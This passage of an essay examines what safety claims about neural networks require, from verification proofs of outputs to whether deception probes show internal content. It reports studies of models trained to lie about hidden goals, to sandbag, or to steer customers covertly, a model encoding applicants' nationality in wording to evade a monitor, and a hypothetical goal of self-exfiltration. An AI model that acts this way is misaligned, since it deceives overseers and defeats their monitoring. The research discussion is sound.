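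Prediction also bears on which algorithm we should attribute to a network that makes mistakes. Suppose a network fits the three-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A second algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, so by a strict causal test the network runs the second algorithm and never errs. Piccinini and Tucker disagreed over a similar question about faulty devices. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may still have reason to attribute the simpler algorithm if simple algorithms usually let us predict more, or if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and corrects it. This is plausible, but the first reason makes the choice of algorithm depend partly on what we want to predict.

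The study of Llama tested only one proposed algorithm for each task, so it shows that locating an algorithm's variables can be useful, but it doesn't rule out that locating another algorithm's variables would have been useful too. Choosing among rival algorithms like those Méloux and colleagues found would require locating several in the same network and comparing their predictions. Exclusive OR is a poor task for this because it has only four possible inputs, so apart from noise, the network never receives a new one. A language task would provide more inputs on which the predictions could differ. But the algorithm that checks whether pairs are the same and the one that checks whether they are different would make identical predictions for every input.

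## Safety claims that need no account of internal content

Two algorithms that make the same predictions for every input also give the same outputs. Someone who only wants to know whether a network can produce a dangerous output may therefore not have to choose between them. Other safety claims say more about what happens inside the network, so it helps to sort them by what they require:

- An output claim limits what the network can produce over a set of inputs, for example "no input in set S produces an output in set T".
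- A component claim says that a part of the network makes a causal difference to its behaviour.
- An algorithm claim says that the network runs a certain kind of algorithm, such as a search through possible moves.

A label-swap test helps show whether a claim depends on how we label a system's internal states. If one state is labelled 1 and another 0, or one "same" and another "different", we swap the labels throughout, leave the network unchanged, and check whether the claim is still true. "Gate G computes AND" fails because G computes OR after the swap. "G's output is high only when both inputs are high" passes. A claim that passes may still depend on how we group the system's states, which Shagrir also wants content to determine, so we have to check that separately.

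### No input in S produces an output in T

Consider a network with inputs x1 and x2, hidden units h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and output y = h1 + h2. Let S be the set of inputs with x1 and x2 both between 0.4 and 0.6, and let T be the set of outputs above 0.3. S is infinite, so we can't test its members one by one.

We can instead work out the range of each quantity. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.2, and y lies between 0 and 0.4. This doesn't exclude outputs above 0.3, because it allows both hidden units to reach 0.2 together, which can't happen. So we split S into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and y is at most 0.2. If x2 is larger, then h1 is 0 and y is again at most 0.2. Therefore, no input in S produces an output in T.

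Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools also carry bounds from layer to layer and split the problem into cases. One of the competition's standard problems involves 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. It takes five numbers about the aircraft as inputs and produces five outputs, the smallest of which determines the advice. Here S is a set of ranges for the inputs, and T is a condition on the outputs.

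Output claims easily pass the label-swap test. The proof above doesn't depend on what h1 = 0 represents. The claim would still hold even if we replaced the hidden units, provided that every input still gave the same output. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen relied on this when they designed one set of problems in the competition. They rewrite a network as another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. The change in internal structure affects how long a proof takes, but not whether the claim is true.

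Fodor, Shagrir, Piccinini and Egan could all accept such a claim. Piccinini would treat it as a claim about which strings of digits the network produces from which other strings. Fodor would say that if the network computes, its states represent something, but one can make the claim without saying that the network computes. Shagrir thinks content determines which of several automata counts as a system's computation, but the claim is true whichever one counts. Egan would see some mathematical content in the claim, because describing a chip's voltages as x1, x2 and y already gives them that content.

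The step from numbers to voltages also limits what a proof establishes. Many verification tools treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so an output close to the edge of T may fall inside it on one computer and outside it on another. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues checked every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. They gave full marks to a counterexample whose output missed T by up to 0.0001, but did not count it as refuting another tool's proof. Kirchhoff's complaint about the Laplacian applies here too, since the proof is about an idealised network that the running network only approximates.

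### Proofs built from an analysis of the weights

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to prove a claim about its outputs by checking fewer cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had one layer and had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences of four numbers, few enough to test them all, and the networks got 99.92 percent right on average.

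The team found that the networks give each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size, then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. Because this produces a weighted average, a proof need only check sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, to cover 3, 5, 9, 7, we keep the largest number, 9, and the final 7, and fill the other places with 9s, 7s, and either 3s or 5s, but not both. Roughly speaking, if the network gets all of these sequences right, it also gets 3, 5, 9, 7 right. Shorter proofs also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike.

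| Proof | Operations, to the nearest power of 2 | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five points of accuracy. The third takes sixteen times fewer operations than the second but loses much more accuracy.

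A compact proof assumes that any part of a network the analysis leaves unexplained behaves in the way that would hurt accuracy most. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Compact proofs avoid this danger because a mistaken or incomplete analysis lowers the accuracy they guarantee but does not make the guarantee false.

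For the same reason, the proof doesn't require the network's internal states to have content. The researchers describe the network as paying more attention to larger numbers, which makes its states sound as if they are about size. This description, which Egan would call a gloss, helped them find the proof but is not one of its premises.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of similar length that used the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplification better. So a proof about outputs can be evidence for an account of the mechanism, but not for one set of labels over another, since two accounts that differ only in their labels lead to the same proof.

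Researchers have not yet made the method work on larger networks, mainly because small errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues approximated several of a network's matrices separately, each with a small error. Their bound on the total error assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way. It was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could, in principle, build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activations in several layers as sums of shared "features". To bound the error after each layer, the method multiplies the previous bound by the most that the layer can magnify an error, then adds a new error. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.3 after the second, 0.7 after the third and 1.5 after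 the fourth. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the bound on the whole model was too loose to be informative, and the method gave informative bounds only within single feed-forward layers.

### What a part contributes

Researchers usually support a component claim with an ablation test, in which they switch off part of a network, or replace its activations, and measure what changes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish such interventions from methods that only observe a network's weights and activations. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of their networks' attention that depends on the order of the four numbers, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent, which means the removed part makes almost no difference to the answers.

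The result of removing a component can depend on what replaces it. In the small network that compares two pairs of objects, h1 and h2 respond to the first pair. If we set both to 0, the network gets 8 of the 16 possible inputs wrong. These are all the inputs where the first pair doesn't match, since both units are already 0 when it does. If we give the units the values they have on a randomly chosen input, the network is right half the time on every input. Accuracy is 50 percent either way, but someone who zeroed the units and tested only matching first pairs would conclude that the units do nothing. Anyone who makes a component claim should therefore state which values they inserted and which inputs they tested.

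Component claims pass the label-swap test. The network makes the same 8 mistakes whether we label equal values of h1 and h2 "same" or "different".

These claims can still depend on how we divide a network into components. *Interactions between crosscoder features* compares crosscoders trained on the same story-writing model. In one layer, the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit for each token (a word or part of a word). With an ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10 percent of the performance preserved by the full set of features. With a crosscoder trained to reduce interactions between features, it preserved 63 percent. So the claim that a single feature at each unit preserves most of the performance is true under one division of the activations and false under the other. This is Shagrir's grouping problem again, but the researchers didn't need content to define either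 division, since they trained the second crosscoder to limit the combined effects of features on the next layer.

None of the four philosophers would say that a component claim commits us to content. Fodor and Shagrir agree that a machine's parts respond only to physical form, and Egan places facts about causes inside the theory. Piccinini would warn against inferring too much from an ablation, because a part can affect a result without having that result as its function, just as a heart makes noise without that being its function. The names researchers give to components can still imply content. If switching off some units makes a model stop refusing requests, researchers may call them "refusal units". That name adds a claim about what the units are for, or what they represent, and the experiment alone establishes neither.

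### Claims about the kind of algorithm

Suppose someone claims that a network chooses its moves in a game by search. We can define search without mentioning content. The network forms several candidate states, computes a score for each using the same procedure, and produces the output that corresponds to the candidate with the best score.

This claim also passes the label-swap test. The aircraft networks choose the advice with the smallest output, as if the outputs were penalties. If we reversed the sign of all five outputs and chose the largest, we would get the same advice but call the outputs scores. Likewise, a search for the highest score becomes a search for the lowest penalty, but it is still a search. A claim that names a logical operation, such as "the last step is an AND gate", may become false after the swap, although the last step would still depend on both earlier ones.

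Regrouping is a bigger threat, because almost any algorithm can be mapped onto a network unless we limit which mappings count. A claim about which algorithm a network runs is therefore incomplete until someone states those limits, but they can do so without saying what the network's states represent.

Of the three kinds of claim, this one divides the philosophers most. Fodor would infer from it that the network represents something, without having to say what. Piccinini would reject that inference, since a program can search a list for "mmp" when none of the strings on the list means anything. He would also want more than a pattern of causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, and they note that Piccinini denies this. Egan would put the search, its structures and the scores (as values of a mathematical function) in the theory.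 She would put the claim that the candidates stand for moves in a game in the gloss.

For safety, it may be enough that the network implements the search, even if it also implements a second automaton that does no searching. Shagrir could object that we would then need content to decide whether the search is what the network really computes. But he agrees that implementation doesn't depend on content, and the search affects the output whichever automaton he counts as the computation. This reply works only if the limits on mapping the network's states to an automaton's states are strict enough to make "it implements a search" informative.

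People who worry about search in AI systems are often worried about a specific kind, such as a search through plans for escaping supervision. Describing a search this way requires saying what its candidates represent, which the definition above does not do.

### Content in the specification

We do need to refer to content to explain why anyone chose a particular S and T. The specifications for the aircraft networks consist of numbers, but engineers care about those numbers because they describe real aircraft. If a sensor reported distances in feet instead of metres, the proof would still be valid, but it would no longer be evidence that the aircraft was safe.

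The problem is greater when T is a set of texts, such as weapon instructions. Formally, T is just a set of strings, and a proof about it needs no account of what they mean. But someone has to know what the strings mean to decide which ones belong in T.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) say in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification". Their verifier for language models therefore relies on an oracle, a program that accepts or rejects each response, and all its guarantees are relative to that oracle. They use three oracles. The first rejects any response that contains one of 3,294 email addresses from a public collection of Enron messages. The second applies rules for spotting insecure code. The third is a trained classifier that rejects a response if the response, or any opening part of it, gets a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

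A response either contains an address from the list or doesn't, so there is little room for dispute. The classifier is a neural network and can be wrong about what people find toxic. A proof that a model rarely produces text the classifier rejects is valid even if the classifier is poor, but it is then weak evidence about how toxic the model's text is.

The set of false statements would be even harder to specify. The oracles in *BEAVER* check only the response, and "it is raining in Paris" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. No fixed set of strings contains all the false statements and no true ones, so a specification would also have to include the date and the relevant facts.

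Content can also enter through S. The safeNLP problems in the verification competition concern small networks that classify sentences, including questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, and a language model turned every version into a list of numbers. S is the smallest box that contains all the versions of a sentence, and the claim is that the classifier puts every point in the box in the same class. Whether the rewordings preserve the meaning is a question about English. The box may also leave out valid rewordings that the designers didn't generate, and it contains points that don't correspond to any sentence.

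These safety claims don't require the network's internal states to have content. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because people who know the language can follow them. They would be just as dangerous if they came from a library book or a machine that types letters at random. The meaning of the text depends on conventions its readers share, which we can learn by asking them. An internal activation has no such readers, so to say what it is about we need a theory of content, and philosophers still dispute whether such a theory should be based on causes, functions or something else.

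A network's internals and the meaning of its text to users can also vary separately. If we replaced the internals with different ones that produced the same text, the text would mean the same to its users. In Rescorla's example, two societies get the same numerals from identical machines but read them as different numbers. Similarly, if two communities read the same strings differently, the same network's response might be a weapon recipe for one and nonsense for the other.

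Fodor drew a similar line when he said that the programmer's reading of a printout has no bearing on what the machine does. Piccinini and Egan can also accept that a response is false, or dangerous, for the people who read it. Shagrir might point out that output tokens are states of the system too, and that readers, like the users of a laptop, may help determine what the system computes. But the readers' conventions are enough to put a string in T, whatever he concludes about the computation. A claim that the network lied would need more than false text, because it is also about the state that produced the text.

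### How far the guarantees reach

In the main track of the 2026 competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Most of these problems involve small networks or small sets of inputs. In one set, for example, the tools have to show that an image classifier's answer stays the same when no colour value in the image changes by more than 1/255 of its range. The two classifiers in that set have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million weights, but all its problems concern changes to particular images, and in some only one pixel changes. Even networks trained to be provably robust can be hard to verify. For six such image classifiers, the organisers report that the winning tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 claims within 1,000 seconds each.

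For large language models, safety claims need to be about how probable an output in T is. These models usually choose each token at random according to a probability distribution, and nearly every token has at least a tiny probability. The claim "This model never produces an output in T" is therefore almost always false.

Wadhwa and colleagues bound this probability for one prompt at a time. Their program builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose that after some steps, the finished responses that the oracle accepts have a total probability of 0.60, those it rejects have 0.25, and unfinished responses have the remaining 0.15. The chance that the model gives an acceptable response is then between 0.60 and 0.75. These bounds are certain for that model and prompt. The program needs only the model's next-token probabilities to compute them,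 without using internal activations.

The tests covered five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights, and the code and toxicity tests took about two minutes per prompt. A prompt counted as safe if the chance of an acceptable response was at least 90 percent, and as risky if it was lower. Of 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text from the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 279 were found to be risky, one was found to be safe and 20 were left undecided. The method can therefore handle very large networks, though in these tests it mostly proved that they were unsafe.

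Each bound covers a single prompt, so the researchers used a random sample to make a statistical estimate about many prompts. For each model, they estimated with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts in their privacy test gave it more than a 10 percent chance of revealing a listed address. The estimate doesn't cover other kinds of prompts. The bounds also assume a particular way of drawing tokens at random and a maximum response length of 16 tokens in the privacy test and 32 in the other two, which is about a sentence or two. The number of responses to check grows so fast with length that the researchers leave longer ones to future work.

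## Safety claims that name what a network represents

Proofs about a network's outputs can't show whether it lied, so safety researchers also make claims about what its internal states stand for, such as "this direction in the activations represents deception" or "the model registers that it is being tested". They usually support these claims with a probe, a classifier trained on the network's internal activations to predict a label such as "deceptive" or "honest".

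Barez and colleagues warn that researchers need to consider carefully what the presence of information in a network entitles them to conclude. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a standard. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
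2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding takes these from theories of representation that many philosophers accept, and treats them as building blocks rather than a strict definition.

### Applying the criteria to a probe

A probe tests the information criterion directly. Let Z be the label and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

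I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the label before we see the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the responses are deceptive, H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose the probe's average loss on responses it wasn't trained on is 0.3 bits. (The loss is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability.) The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than the loss, so the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about whether a response is deceptive.

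To test whether a model uses information about a property, we have to remove that information, leave information about other properties alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the way we would expect from losing it. In one of Harding's examples, a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the intervention brings both to 50 percent, the model was using information about singular and plural. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else. Similarly, if a state helps a model keep denying something, removing the information it carries should make an admission more likely, and not just garble the model's English.

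We don't know how the later layers read the activations, so Harding uses probes to stand in for those layers. The intervention has to make predictions of the label less certain for every plausible probe, or in practice for a good sample of such probes.

Harding's test for misrepresentation is to move the activations towards the correct label and see whether the output improves. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked models whether they had just lied, and discarded cases where a model had answered honestly but then confessed to lying. Suppose we changed the activations in one of those cases until the probes predicted "honest". If the false confession then disappeared, Harding's test would imply that the original activations had misrepresented an honest answer as a lie.

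Researchers who build deception probes often test only whether a model's activations carry information about deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes what several directions in a model "encode", based on the examples that activate them most, but lists the lack of causal validation among its limitations. *AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can detect falsification without detecting its cause. It replayed transcripts of agents running on Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations. The probe ranked transcripts containing falsification above others with a score of 0.979 (chance is 0.5), but Gemini had produced the falsehoods, so the state the probe found in GLM could not have caused them.

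### How well deception probes work

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several probes on the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes on situations unlike the training data, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). A simple linear classifier worked best. Cooney and colleagues describe the training method as placing factual statements after a system prompt that calls for either honesty or deception, then teaching the classifier to tell the model's activations in the two cases apart.

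Goldowsky-Dill's team reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the alarm threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of scores for whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive responses in a role-playing test.

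Cooney and colleagues also wanted to know whether probes could catch lies that a model was trained to tell. This is hard to test, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it or just repeat it by reflex. So they trained 13 models to hold a secret that affects their behaviour. One assumes its user is a woman. Asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, but it denies having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only denials where the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, showed that it had the secret in mind.

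The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For the Apollo probe, the median fell from 0.85 on lies told under instruction to 0.52 on trained lies, where guessing gives 0.50. A new probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that judged the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to select the lies.

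A later study had more success with a larger probe and much more data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The ranking scores were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 on one trained to sandbag in mathematics. In one comparison, two models deny having the same goal, but only one has it. The probe separated their denials with a score of 0.995, although the visible transcripts had the same structure.

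Ranking scores make probes look better than balanced accuracy does. In the earlier study, the Apollo probe still had a ranking score of 0.75 on trained lies when its balanced accuracy was almost at chance. *AgentDecept* reports that its probe had a ranking score of 0.979 but caught only 18.9 percent of the falsified transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of neutral turns. Even so, the results of Hollinsworth and colleagues are good evidence that some models' activations carry information about whether a denial is a lie, though we still need to ask exactly what that information is about.

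### Deception, falsehood or a role

Suppose we train a probe on two kinds of response. In one, a model told to be honest says that Paris is in France. In the other, a model told to play a liar says that Paris is in Italy. The probe finds a direction that is active only in the liar's responses. The table shows three things the direction might represent, and when it should be active in each case.

| Response | Deception | Falsehood | Playing a role |
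|---|---|---|---|
| Training: told to be honest, says Paris is in France | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Training: told to play a liar, says Paris is in Italy | active | active | active |
| New: asked for an example of a false sentence, writes "Paris is in Italy" | inactive | active | inactive |
| New: asked to play a pirate, correctly says Paris is in France | inactive | inactive | active |
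| New: misleads the user with a true statement | active | inactive | inactive |

All three readings fit the training data, just as "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all fit what usually makes a frog snap. We can test the last three rows, but the results may suggest yet another reading. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that some of its probes responded to a prompt that called for deception even when the model's output was correct. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of training prompts accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in probe performance, and concluded that the prompts capture deceptive intent. A state that tracks an instruction to deceive would explain such a result just as well as a state that tracks an intention to deceive, because the two occur together in this kind of training.

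Labeling the examples is also hard. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK in which the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also wrote stage directions, such as "I snap to attention". The benchmark would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction, in which case it was not deceiving anyone.

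Smith and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether a model represents that it is being tested. When they asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt most likely had, it often answered "AI safety researcher", an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real users. But Gemini may have worked this out only when asked, without representing it while answering the President. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have drawn its attention to the issue.

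In a third case, a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false and contradicted what Gemini says elsewhere, but it wasn't a lie, because Gemini believed it.

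### Putting the claims in terms of causes and functions

Egan would call "this direction represents deception" a gloss. Her theory would include the state's effects and, in its ecological component, the correlations between the state and its circumstances. Piccinini could add what the state is for. The table shows how each might rewrite the two claims.

| Content | Causes | Function |
|---|---|---|
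| This direction represents deception. | Activity along it rises when pressure makes the model deny what it otherwise affirms, and reducing the activity makes such denials rarer. | The activity has the function of producing those denials under pressure. |
| The model registers that it is being tested. | Test prompts put the model in a state that other prompts seldom produce, and the state makes harmful answers rarer. | Making harmful answers rarer in tests is what the state is for. |

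The rewritten claims still refer to the meaning of the model's sentences, but not of its activations. Researchers can also test the causal claims with the interventions Harding recommends for her use criterion.

Researchers already work with something similar. On one of the definitions that Hollinsworth and colleagues use, a model believes a statement if it denies the statement under some pressure or incentive but very probably asserts it once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible. This defines belief by what the model would say. Such a definition can go wrong, as in the case of Gemini and Qwen, where it counts "I am Qwen" as a lie if we treat the system prompt as pressure. To exclude this case, we have to add conditions, such as how the model responds to evidence that it can't be Qwen. A defender of content will say that we know which conditions to add only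 because we already understand what belief is. Egan's answer to Mace and Roskies, that an idea can guide the search for a causal theory without being part of the theory, applies here too.

Smith and colleagues mention the more radical option of giving up on intentional states and measuring only behaviour. We could vary how obvious it is that a model is being evaluated and see whether its answers change. They think this might be more fruitful in practice, but point out that such a method would not strictly be a deception detector.

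### Error and new cases

A state that represents something can be wrong about it, but an exception to a mere correlation isn't an error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for error. Some philosophers would give the possibility of error little weight, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it needn't be a test for whether a state represents anything.

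The model trained to sandbag in mathematics shows why error matters. When the model denied sandbagging, the probe scored 0.63, little better than chance. Either the probe missed a lie, or the model did not believe it was sandbagging and so told no lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They cite evidence from activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They also found that the probe's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the sandbagging.

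The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because once the example is in the conversation, the denial contradicts something in plain view, and most of the probe's training data consists of contradictions of that sort. So we can't infer from the result what the model believed when there was no example. Someone who describes the model only in causal terms can record both scores and say that no further question remains. That will satisfy a developer who only wants to stop this model from sandbagging, but not one who wants to know whether the model is likely to protect its secret in other ways. It is much more likely to do so if it is aware of having a secret.

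Content claims are also supposed to extend to new situations. Concealing insider trading and deliberately failing a mathematics test involve few of the same words or actions, but we expect one probe to detect both because we think of both as deception. Crane grouped different greetings together for a similar reason. A causal claim covers only the conditions that researchers have tested and any others in which they have reason to expect the same mechanism.

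Calling a direction "deception" doesn't mean it detects every kind of deception equally well. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* started from a probe trained on role-playing examples, which had a ranking score of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading but only 0.606 on sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues found that matching probes to particular types of deception could improve scores by up to 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a single universal probe.

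Smith and colleagues explain why a universal probe for deception might not exist. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can use this pattern to predict its play. Yet the program may have no internal state for discovered attacks, because each one results from a new search through possible moves. If a model's deceptions arose in this way, it could be true and useful to say that the model is deceptive, but false to say that a particular direction represents deception. For a probe to work in new cases, the cases must share an internal mechanism. A causal theory can describe that mechanism, while the idea of deception only suggests where to look for it.

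### Training as a source of function

Piccinini can allow for error if the state has a function. But he ties an artefact's function to what its makers or users want, and nobody wants a deployed model to deceive its developers. On his account, a state that reliably causes the model to deceive them does not have the function of doing so, which is the wrong result for the cases that worry safety researchers most.

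Training is another source of functions. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, internal states represent the world when they have relations to it that a system can exploit and they interact to serve some function. Natural selection and learning can both stabilise such functions. Harding applies this account to trained networks, since training favours some behaviours because of their results. On this view, an internal state misrepresents an input if it leads the network to process that input as though it had a property it lacks.

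Smith and colleagues discuss a case in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another copy decided on them from the summaries. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. No user needed this wording, but training kept it because it conveyed information about nationality without the monitor penalising it. We can therefore say that conveying this information is the wording's function, and that the wording fails if it puts a favoured applicant at a disadvantage.

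The function leaves open whether the model was being deceptive. The model may have planned to mislead the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about certain nationalities. Training would have rewarded either. Smith and colleagues compare the second possibility to an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without thinking about what they believe. So a function fixed by training can determine what counts as an error, but it may not distinguish a lie from a reflex.

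Networks also go through several kinds of training. Harding notes that language models first learn to predict text and are then tuned for a different objective, and that it is unclear whether what they pick up from a single prompt should count as training too. Suppose an earlier stage rewarded a model for honesty and a later one taught it to deny knowing the user's gender. The state that produces the denial succeeds by the later standard but fails by the earlier one. Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task. This works for an experiment, but then the experimenter decides what counts as an error, much as Egan says a scientist decides what counts as a mistake by the frog.

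A state's function is what training selected it for, so we also can't use the function to predict what will happen in new situations. A state selected for its effects in tests may have quite different effects outside them, and we need causal evidence to find out whether it does.

### The case for keeping content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms need the idea of content. They distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the part of the network that carries that content. Researchers use "feature" both for a vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, and for its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so it is easy to mistake a discovery about one for a discovery about the other. Williams and colleagues think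 content makes sense of the causal interactions among vehicles.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers points out that talk of features hides differences between kinds of content. A state might represent a property, such as being a test, or a whole proposition, such as "this conversation is a test". Philosophers also distinguish a proposition from a system's attitude to it. For example, someone who believes that the house is on fire will probably leave, while someone who intends it to be on fire may try to light it.

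A model can represent tests without taking itself to be in one, which is a serious problem for probes. If a user asks for a story about an AI undergoing a safety evaluation, a state that represents tests may well be active, and a probe trained only on test prompts and ordinary prompts could easily confuse this situation with a real test. The claim that a model "registers that it is being tested" attributes to it a specific proposition and an attitude toward that proposition, and most probes test for neither.

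Williams and colleagues make a similar point about lying. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can all involve falsehoods that aren't lies. On the usual philosophical definitions, lying requires asserting something you don't believe, and deception requires intending to cause a false belief. Williams and colleagues argue that the hope of finding deception by looking inside a model depends on this richer notion. If we instead counted a model as deceptive whenever its outputs reliably misled people, we could just look at the outputs and their effects.

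This last argument is too hasty, because we may want to look inside a model to predict an output before it appears, or to catch one that its readers can't check. If a certain state usually precedes sabotage, a developer can use it as a warning without deciding whether it is an intention, a response to an instruction, or something else. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, meaning that it is enough to detect something that correlates with lying. They think current methods may achieve it.

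Someone who avoids talk of content can also accept many of Chalmers's distinctions by describing attitudes in terms of their effects. If a model believes it is being tested, that state should affect how it uses its tools and answers unrelated questions. If it is only writing a story about a test, the effects should mostly stay within the story. An experimenter can check this by inserting the state into other tasks. This would distinguish believing from imagining, but we would still have to explain why the state is about tests rather than, for instance, long and oddly formal prompts.

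It is unclear how exact an answer we need. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. They ask whether the person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and suggest that there may be no deeper fact about which of these the belief includes. On their view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it lets us predict its behaviour. Egan could accept the predictions and treat the attribution as a placeholder for causes that nobody has yet worked out.

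A placeholder such as "believes" is hardest to replace in what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope". A safety argument might rest on the claim that the probability is below 5 percent that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The claim matters because a model aware of such a goal could pursue it by different means in many situations, including untested ones. We can't yet list the states and effects that would replace "believes" in that claim, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support such claims either.

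Sometimes, though, the causal claim is more useful. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny having this goal. It behaves normally with customers on the free tier. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2 percent of its denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who questioned only that persona could receive a denial that the probe does not flag, even though the same network would still send enterprise customers to Bird Labs.
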